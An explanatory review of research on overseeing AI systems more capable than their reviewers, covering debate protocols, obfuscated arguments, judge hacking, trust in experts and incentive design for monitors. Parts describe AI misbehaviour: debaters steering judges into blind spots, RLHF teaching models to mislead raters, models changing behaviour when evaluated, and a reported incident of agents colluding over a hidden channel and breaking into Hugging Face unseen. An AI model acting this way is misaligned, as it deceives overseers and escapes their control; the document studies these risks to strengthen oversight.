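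If fewer people entered the field, the number of experts would fall slowly. Suppose a field has a steady number of experts, spread evenly across careers of 35 years. About 3% of them retire each year. If only half as many new people qualified, the total would fall by about 1.4% a year, or 14% over ten years. Deskilling could happen much faster, because it affects people who already work in the field. But it may be easier to reverse, since retraining an expert takes less time than training a new one.

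### Practising without AI

The most common proposal is to have people work regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the software switched off and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it. The World Economic Forum article compares such periods to requiring pilots to fly without the autopilot. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that graduate education and hiring in mathematics rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where people have to show that they understand the work. A paper alone is weaker evidence of understanding when AI could have written it.

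None of these sources reports a test of whether such measures preserve the ability to catch an AI system's errors. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with a mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of answers, but it involved students learning a skill rather than experts maintaining one.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular work without AI is enough to preserve doctors' skills. After the software was introduced, its doctors still performed 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If their skills did decline, doing nearly half their colonoscopies unaided didn't prevent it. Dedicated training might work better, particularly if doctors learned afterwards what they had missed, which they usually don't in ordinary practice. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to such training and later comparing how all of them perform without AI.

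## Theory of when checking is easier than producing

A decline in people's skills would matter less if judging work took much less skill than producing it, as it does for some problems. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a person can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box, without knowing any techniques for solving one.

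Computer scientists compare the difficulty of finding and checking answers by how fast the work grows as problems get bigger. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square. At size 100, a method that takes the square of the size needs 10,000 steps, while one whose work doubles with each extra unit of size needs about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question of whether a sudoku of any given size has a solution is in NP, because a correctly filled grid is such a proof. Most researchers believe that NP contains questions that are not in P, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved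 it.

A small change to the question can remove the advantage checking has over producing. A filled grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows an equally short kind of proof that a large sudoku has none. A delivery company can easily check that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres, but may have no way to check that it is the shortest possible.

### Work without a simple check

Much of the work people want from AI systems is hard to check, more like finding the shortest route than solving a sudoku. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent makes many judgement calls and has to respect unwritten requirements, such as not analysing hundreds of subgroups and then reporting only the most surprising result. If it compared 200 subgroups at the usual 5% significance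 level and there were no real effects, about ten comparisons would look significant by chance. An expert who read only the finished paper would see one of those ten and might find nothing wrong with it.

Premise 1 of the argument looks strong here, since a reviewer might have to redo much of the project to be sure of the result. But perhaps a critic with access to the agent's files can find the flaw for her. If the critic shows her the other 199 comparisons, she only has to understand why they make the result worthless, which takes a few minutes to explain. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such evidence a witness, meaning something that establishes an error and that a person can verify from a short excerpt of the work. Examples include a counterexample to a mathematical claim and a test that a piece of software fails.

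This reply covers much work but not all of it. Marro and colleagues accept that subjective questions often have no witnesses. An apparent flaw may also be harmless. For example, the researchers may have announced in advance which subgroup they would report and run the other comparisons for a different purpose. A judge who heard only the critic would then reject sound work, so the other side needs a chance to answer.

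### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this exchange into a game for training AI systems:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither can profit by cooperating with the other.

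"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of the answer after each statement, and would have been wrong at least once. So the debate should continue until one side can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because abandoning her answer counts as admitting defeat.

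A debate therefore follows a single line of argument and leaves out nearly everything else one could say about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert program's move is good, but she can watch two copies of the program play to the end and then count the score. If both play well, the one game she sees is evidence about all the games they could have played.

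Irving and colleagues hope that AI systems trained on many such debates will learn to give honest answers, because honest answers are easier to defend. This depends on their central claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. After training, users need only the opening answer and can skip the debate.

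### What a judge could decide with perfect debaters

The theoretical case for debate models the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, and assumes that the debaters play perfectly. Longer debates allow this judge to decide harder questions.

| Statements in the debate | When the answer is "yes" | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
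| One, by Alice | Alice can make a statement that convinces the judge | NP |
| Two | Alice can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alice can win whatever Bob says at each turn | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, researchers believe, much harder questions, such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues' proof is short because theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can be written as such a game, in which Alice tries to find a move that succeeds against every reply. The judge only has to decide who won at the end.

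A dispute over a sum shows how this can work. Suppose a list contains 1,024 numbers between 0 and 100, and their true total is 51,200. Alice claims the total is 51,250, and the judge has no time to add up the list.

Bob disputes the total, and the rules require Alice to give separate totals for the first and second halves of the list. She gives 25,000 and 26,250, which add up to her claim. The first figure is right, but the second should be 26,200. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, so Bob can always find one to dispute. He picks the second half, and Alice has to split that in turn. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single number. Alice has to say that the 700th number is 97, but the judge looks it up and finds 47.

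The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of 1,023 additions. For a list of about a million numbers, twenty rounds would be enough. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could have disputed any half, and the last number would still have matched the list. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, and the judge ends up testing whether a single number is prime.

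So the judge can settle a question she could not have answered alone, and premise 1 is false under these conditions. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory only an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes mistakes. Most of the later theory is an attempt to do without the first assumption.

### Obfuscated arguments

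Bob wins the dispute over the sum because he can work out which half is wrong. In other disputes, he may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find the error.

Suppose the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know it is not prime, because a quick test can show this without revealing the factors. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. To know which one, her opponent Bob would have to factor the number, which is far beyond his computing power. If he guesses, he has a 0.1% chance of being right. Otherwise he disputes a true statement and loses.

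This is an obfuscated argument. Alice has replaced an easy question with 1,000 hard ones. The judge could run the quick test herself here, but most questions have no such test. Bob doesn't know where the false step is, and Alice need not know either. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that such arguments arose unplanned in experiments Barnes described in 2020, and they think debaters would probably drift towards them in some settings.

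The judge can't reject every long argument whose steps nobody can fault, because a correct argument may look the same. Knowing that each step seems reliable doesn't help much either. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being right and the conclusion needs them all, the conclusion has only a 37% chance.

### Debates that limited debaters can win

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the first remedy, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. They proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win if the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The judge still needs to examine only a few of these steps. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained in 2025 that writing out the whole argument for software would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in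 advance. The argument about prime factors could not be written out this way, because each range contains more than 10²⁹⁰ candidates.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each sub-claim is and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

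In the dispute about the 600-digit number, Bob could give each of the 1,000 assertions a probability of 99.9%. One of them is false, so his estimates are right on average. Alice has to say where he is wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either, so the argument that worked for her under the old rules now fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in this protocol an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, without much more computing effort than the prover uses. They also proved that an honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator, but only if she has a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If the 600-digit number were prime, all 1,000 assertions would be true, but Bob could still give each of them a probability of 99.9%. Each error would be too small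 for Alice to exploit, but together they would leave her conclusion in doubt, and she would lose unless she found a different argument.

So the protocol rejects false claims, but it also rejects true claims that have only fragile arguments. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the current version is from July 2026.

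In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the protocol with a simpler one for the same class of problems. Bob can now either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or choose a sub-claim to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that most of the published papers on a topic support some statistical assumption. If she says that two thirds do when at most half do, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on don't support her. Bob therefore has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of them at random, and at least a 94% chance of catching her at least once in ten independent attempts. If she had instead claimed that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false one would overturn the majority, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. In that case, Bob can object that the claim is too fragile.

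The measure of fragility, written ρ, is 4 in the first case, because Bob's chance of success is at least 1 in 4. If the debate goes through *d* levels of sub-claims, his chance is at least 1 in ρ^*d*. With three levels and 99 sub-claims at each, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one in a single debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of reaching one at least once.

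The new protocol also has stronger guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can win on average over many questions, but he may have to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues proved that under their rules honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, which should also make training more stable. They also proved that no protocol can find the flaw with substantially fewer human verdicts if it can only ask for verdicts and assumes nothing about how they are related, so better rules alone can't solve the problem of fragile arguments.

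This matters more in some subjects than in others. In social science, as both papers point out, a conclusion that depends on every one of a thousand debatable judgements deserves suspicion anyway. In mathematics, a single false step can ruin a proof, so ρ rises with the number of steps, but a computer can check those steps without any debate.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) of a debate that the judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a computation with about a million elementary operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, one bit for Alice's result for that operation, and one for each of its two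 inputs, 23 bits in all. A computation a thousand times as long would need only ten more. More generally, the paper proves that a judge can decide any question that an efficient debate can settle by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

The theorem bears on the shortage of expert reviewing time. If it carried over to people, longer work would hardly increase the time a judge needs. However, it again assumes all-powerful debaters, so obfuscated arguments are still a problem. It also covers only how much the judge reads, not how long she needs to understand it. In a dispute over immunology, judging the one step that Bob names may itself require an immunologist.

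### When the judge is wrong in predictable ways

All of these protocols end with a question that the judge has to answer correctly. She needs some competence to do this, but she doesn't need to be able to produce the work herself. Irving and Askell, cited by Shah and colleagues, suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

A judge who is rarely wrong can still be a poor judge of debates if her mistakes are predictable. Suppose that, in the dispute over the sum, the judge misreads one number in 1,024 at random. Alice's false total then survives about 0.1% of the time, and having the judge look twice would nearly eliminate that chance. Suppose instead that the judge reads every number correctly except the 700th, which she always reads as 97. She is as accurate on average as before, but Alice can put her whole error in the 700th number. Bob, arguing honestly,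 leads the judge to that number, and she rules for Alice every time, no matter how often she rechecks it.

Bob can exploit a blind spot too. If Alice gives the correct total, he can dispute one half after another until the judge reaches the 700th number and wrongly concludes that Alice lied. Neither debater needs to understand the judge's psychology, because training rewards whatever wins. This form of judge hacking is particularly effective because the protocol itself brings the dispute to the place where the judge is wrong. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) calls for solutions to the problem.

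Human judges seem to have blind spots of this kind. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that people's verdicts shifted towards debaters who used devices such as jargon and long-windedness. AI judges' errors can also lean in one direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70% of the errors were false positives.

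*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. It lists systematic human error among the problems still to solve. Irving (2025) sketched a partial solution in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may choose up to that fraction of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. The other debater, Alice, wins only if her argument still holds after those replacements.

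With a 1% allowance, Bob could overwrite ten of the 1,024 numbers. Alice could no longer defend an exact total, even the true one. But she could defend the claim that the total is above 50,000, because changing ten numbers between 0 and 100 can lower a total of 51,200 by at most 1,000. Like prover-estimator debate, this protocol trades the ability to defend fragile claims for protection against false ones.

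Irving identified a serious difficulty with this assumption. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. The assumption would still be true, but it wouldn't protect anyone. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. Irving suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of larger and more expert teams that had more time, where this improves accuracy. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". Wei Dai also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the dispute. One per cent of all the questions in the world would easily cover a list of 1,024 numbers, and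 then Alice could never win.

Using a jury instead of a single judge might also help if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each misread a different number, the majority reads every number correctly, and Alice has no error to exploit. If they all misread the 700th, the jury is no better than one judge. Three judges who each make ordinary mistakes 10% of the time, independently of one another, produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time, but if they are all wrong about the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

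So far, juries of AI models look more like the second kind. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best member alone, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result. Statistical methods can protect a jury against a corrupt minority, but not against a bias that most jurors share. *RoPoLL* describes a method that tolerates bad judgements from up to half of the jurors. Human juries drawn from different professions or cultures might have more varied blind spots than AI models, but they would share some, such as the limits of human memory.

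*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for human error. The guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and users of the method must supply both rates. Rates measured in ordinary use would be too optimistic if the AI system could choose which checks the person faces.

### Grading answers that nobody fully understands

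Marro and colleagues used the idea of recognising specific flaws to compare AI models when people can no longer write hard enough questions or verify the answers. They replaced correctness with what they call critique-resilient correctness. An answer counts as correct if a given group of critics, working within fixed limits, fails to produce an error that a judge can confirm. This standard is weaker than truth because, although a confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, a wrong answer can pass if its critics are poor.

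In their protocol, one model writes a question and answers it. Every other model may attack the question as badly posed or the answer as wrong, and a single confirmed objection removes the question. This stops a model from winning with questions that nobody could answer. The other models then try to answer the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each one looks for errors in their answers. It can also object that an answer leaves out so much that no one can check it in a reasonable time, and the answer loses if the judges agree.

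The two sides may debate a disputed objection for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote on it. If the vote is unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise, the objection goes to a person, who only has to decide whether it is right.

Marro and colleagues tested this on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of late 2025. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which made 352 questions and 2,464 possible answers by other models. The human adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science. They spent about 90 hours on the work and could use any tool, including AI. The resulting ranking was similar to the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order).

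Weak models were good enough as adjudicators. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with any one of the eight models, even GPT-3.5, the ranking hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. They also used a newer model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for ground truth. Judged this way, the eight models answered correctly between 16% and 99% of the time, while their critiques were right 88% to 96% of the time. So on these questions, a model that rarely produced a right answer could still recognise errors, contrary to premise 1. But none of the models had been trained with rewards for hiding errors from their judges, which is the situation the theory of debate addresses.

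Marro and colleagues also looked for wrong answers that the protocol had missed. Two incompatible answers to the same question can't both be right, and 4.2% of the pairs of surviving answers were incompatible. The figure was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They take this as a sign that the protocol misses fewer errors as models improve. It could also mean that the leading models make the same mistakes, since two models that give the same wrong answer don't contradict each other.

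## How people without expertise rely on experts, and whether that extends to AI

People often rely on experts without deciding any question about the work itself, as the judge of a debate must. Patients agree to operations without being able to assess the surgeon's technique, courts act on forensic evidence, company boards approve engineering projects, and ministers appoint central bankers whose models they couldn't follow. Such reliance is probably the best reply to the argument that few people can control advanced AI. If laypeople already direct experts whose work they can't check, they may be able to direct AI systems in the same way.

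Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explained why relying on experts can be rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson could not do the research, assess the evidence or understand it. Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. Anyone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

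Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only experts can tell whether it is a good one. She may still refuse to defer if she has reason to think an expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues.

This account depends on there being other experts. A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and Hardwig expected a biased expert's peers to expose the bias because they can test her arguments. If an AI system surpasses everyone in a field, the chain ends with the system, and it has no human peers to test its arguments. People can rely on less capable systems much as they rely on human experts. For example, a patient can reasonably trust an AI reading of her scan if radiologists have tested the system.

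Relying on human experts does not always work well either. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. Experts did much better than outsiders on GPQA, but its questions had settled answers.

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that users should defer to AI by default, but not completely. The argument for complete deference is that if a system is reliably more accurate than its user, she only lowers her accuracy by mixing in her own judgement. Lange rejects this partly because AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that a human expert has reached the limits of her knowledge. He proposes that users hold back in four situations: the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, there is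 evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something that the system probably did not consider. A patient can recognise the last situation herself, for example if she never mentioned that she had stopped taking her tablets. To recognise the others, she usually needs someone else to have examined the system.

### Five sources of evidence about experts

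Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that it need not be, and asked how a novice could justifiably believe one of two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the two experts make
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases
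5. the experts' track records

A novice cannot assess most of what two specialists say about their subject, but she may notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considered this a real but inconclusive sign of expertise, and a debate between AI systems gives a judge the same kind of sign. Goldman put much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Language models write fluently about nearly everything, so their fluency is very weak evidence that an answer is right.

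Goldman pointed out that followers who believe whatever a guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Likewise, a copy of an AI system adds no evidence by agreeing with the original. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user has no idea which answer to expect. If one system answers yes, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. If the other agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1 if their errors are independent, but stay at 9 to 1 if it is an exact copy. Real systems are somewhere in between. For example, if both are right on 86% of questions and both wrong on 6%, agreement gives odds of about 14 to 1.

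AI models share many of their mistakes, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) adds that two models may agree that a response is balanced when a specialist would disagree with both. A human expert who is less accurate than either model may therefore give a more useful second opinion than another model would, because she is more likely to make different mistakes.

**Credentials.** Established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test score, but a score is weaker evidence of a system's ability than of a person's. Someone who passes a medical examination has usually also spent years with patients, and examiners rely on that experience. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmarks can lead people to mistake competence with language for competence in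 knowing things. Certification also becomes harder once a system surpasses the people who write the test.

**Interests.** Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson who cannot follow the studies can still find out who paid for them. Lange notes that AI systems work without social or economic pressures, which could reduce conflicts of interest, but their developers have commercial interests.

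Training an AI on laypeople's ratings can reward their mistakes, which can have much the same effect as a conflict of interest. Doctors may also want to please their patients, but other doctors decide whether they qualify. Novices are badly placed to notice the problem. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) observes that they often struggle to ask a model good questions or verify its answers.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2001, hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has expertise, without acquiring any herself.

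Track records are also the most promising source of evidence for AI, since a system can make thousands of checkable predictions in a day. But they accumulate only where results become visible soon enough, and a new version of a system may behave differently from the version that was checked. Goldman suggested that people can extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts train, but it is less clear that they can extend it from one AI model to its successor.

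### Expertise for discussing a field

A person can also learn enough about a field to question its experts without being able to do their work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. It consists of fluency in a field's language and arguments, which people acquire by spending a long time with its practitioners. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself. After decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, Collins could discuss their experiments competently but could not have run one. Goldman described a similar, weak sense of "expert" that covers people who know the state of the evidence and what leading researchers think of it.

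*Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) describes a view that even marginalised groups, such as the AIDS activists of ACT-UP, can successfully challenge credentialed experts on highly technical matters. Such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and hard work, and succeed only within a narrow area.

If interactional expertise is enough for a regulator, premise 1 of the argument sets too high a standard. A drug regulator has to know what to ask a company and recognise an evasive answer, but she doesn't have to be able to invent a drug. More people could acquire interactional expertise than could do original research, and one person might acquire it in several fields.

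But regulators get this expertise from people who do the work. If AI systems did most of the research in a field and few people understood it, a regulator would have to learn the field from the systems she was supposed to regulate.

### Whether overseers must be able to think like experts

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that existing institutions work only because the people in them have broadly similar minds. His argument concerns a superintelligent system with limited powers of government, and it has four steps:

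1. People keep an authority in check by following its reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions.
2. All three require cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of the governors and the governed.
3. A superintelligent system would not have this parity with people.
4. So the checks on it would fail, and they would fail together because they depend on the same condition.

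Central banks are subject to the kind of independent checks that would be lost. Even if a bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its leaders and replace them.

Step 2 is doubtful where people can see the results. A legislator who knows no monetary theory can tell that inflation is 9% when the target is 2%. Rost accepts that people might judge a superintelligent system by its record, but he says this could fail because the system might influence the figures people use to judge it, and because nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it. Both problems are serious for economic policy but much smaller for weather forecasts, since a forecasting system cannot change the weather. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

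Steps 3 and 4 are partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it degrades the checks that work on existing institutions. Rost still has to show that real AI systems will reach that point. The analysis also assumes a single AI system, and Rost acknowledges that several systems checking each other could change some of its conclusions.

There is little evidence from existing institutions. A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), rated six current arrangements for governing AI. Accountability was strong at the US Food and Drug Administration, which can order recalls and had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025. Most of these were narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers could still assess. The most capable AI systems fell mainly under their developers' voluntary commitments, the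 weakest of the six designs. Rost points out that the comparison therefore cannot show whether oversight suffers because the systems are so capable or because the rules are so weak.

### Rewards that make honest work pay

Economists approach the problem through incentives. In their standard model, which *Minimal Oversight* (2026) traces to work from the 1970s, a principal hires an agent whose effort she cannot observe, so she bases the agent's pay on results she can observe.

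A homeowner who cannot judge a roofer's work can still give him a reason to do it well, because she can recognise a leak. Suppose cutting corners saves him $1,000 but raises the chance of a leak within five years from 10% to 50%. If she withholds part of the price until five years have passed without a leak, cutting corners lowers his chance of receiving that part by 40 percentage points. Good work is then the better choice for him if she withholds more than $2,500.

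Getting an agent to report its confidence honestly can be harder. Suppose a manager approves an AI system's plans whenever it reports at least 90% confidence. If training rewards approval, a system that is 80% confident does better by reporting 90%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that an approval rule removes the strict incentive to be honest unless the chance of approval rises in a straight line with reported confidence, and that such a rule is not the best one for whoever grants approval.

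Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a weak monitor that oversees a strong AI system. Suppose the strong system controls the temperature of a chemical reactor. The right temperature varies with conditions from 0 to 1 on some scale. The strong system knows the right temperature but may have a bias, such as preferring to run the reactor 0.3 too hot. The monitor doesn't know the right temperature, but it knows the strong system's bias, perhaps from reading the system's written reasoning. The monitor may also have a bias of its own.

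Bergemann and colleagues compare three powers a human could give the monitor. The table applies their formulas to a monitor that prefers the reactor to be 0.1 too hot. The human's loss is the average squared error in the temperature.

| Monitor's power | Loss if the strong system is unbiased | Loss if it is biased by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system, or fix the temperature at 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
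| Choose which temperatures to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the system's rewards freely | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more power can correct more of the strong system's bias, but it also adds its own bias. In this example, the human should let the monitor choose the rewards if the chance that the strong system is biased is above about 12%. If that chance is below about 9%, she should let the monitor only approve or reject.

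Bergemann and colleagues also prove that a menu of rewards can be designed to produce the right temperature in practically every case. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor reports how biased the strong system is, and the human rewards the system in a way that cancels exactly that much bias. The rewards are designed so that if the report is wrong, the strong system will sometimes prefer an absurd temperature, such as 1.8. The monitor would lose more from this than it could gain by misreporting, so it reports the bias accurately.

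In this model, a monitor that could never work out the right temperature itself can ensure that the system chooses it, contrary to premise 1. But the monitor has to know exactly how the strong system's aims differ from the human's, and finding that out may be as hard as judging the system's work. Mistakes would also be dangerous, because if the monitor honestly underestimated the bias by 0.05, the system would choose 1.8 in 5% of cases.

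The proof assumes that the strong system's bias is a single fixed number, that the system responds to rewards exactly as the model predicts, that the human gives up nothing by giving them, and that the monitor and the system cannot make a deal. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised. Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows* adds that the theory doesn't specify who may change the rules when circumstances change.

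### Liability, copies and separate questioning

A surgeon who harms patients can lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. Rost notes that replacing an official has no real equivalent when the agent is not a person. People can still sue an AI system's developer or switch to a competitor, and those penalties fall on people who can retrain the system. This is closer to how societies control cars than doctors, and it works only if someone can trace the harm to the system.

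Copying makes AI errors more widespread but also easier to find. A radiologist's blind spot affects her own patients, while the same blind spot in an AI system affects every hospital that uses it. But the results of testing one copy apply to all of them. If a system passes all 3,000 of a set of representative tests, its users can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. A surgeon who performs 300 operations a year would need ten years to match that record. Testers can also ask an AI system the same question a hundred times in different words, without letting it see its earlier answers. However, these tests are useful only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use, and Rost cites evidence that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

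Investigators can also question AI systems separately and compare their answers, as the police do with suspects. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this can make honesty the best strategy for both systems. Each system's report implies a forecast of what the other will report, and a system gets a larger reward when its forecast is accurate. The designer has to know what each type of system believes about the other, and those beliefs have to differ between types. Bergemann and colleagues also cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen in which a related method recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when researchers trained it to deceive.

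Two copies of one model may give the same wrong answer without communicating, so it is better to question systems with different training. Those systems also have to be kept from coordinating with each other. Knowledge Problem describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden communications channel. They coordinated through it for about three months and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while the people monitoring them had little idea what was happening.

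## Experiments in which people rate AI work, alone and with AI help

However an organisation oversees AI, someone usually has to review the AI's work and decide whether to accept it. Researchers measure how well people do this by comparing their judgments with ground truth.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. Participants answered multiple-choice questions alone or while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. One group answered questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions about short stories from a collection called QuALITY. The stories were about 5,000 words long, too long to read in full in the five minutes participants had per question.

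| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each option in a new conversation. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up in the text.

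People who couldn't answer the questions reliably therefore got better answers out of the model than it gave by itself, which counts against premise 1 of the argument. But the study had only five participants per task, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each group who did far better alone than the others and also beat the model. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which would not happen if nobody knew it. They were overconfident too. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote gave 99% confidence, they were right 81% of the time.

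### Training that makes errors harder to see

The developers of that model had not trained it to win approval for its answers to these particular questions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models in this way, using RLHF. They then asked people to rate answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

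In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

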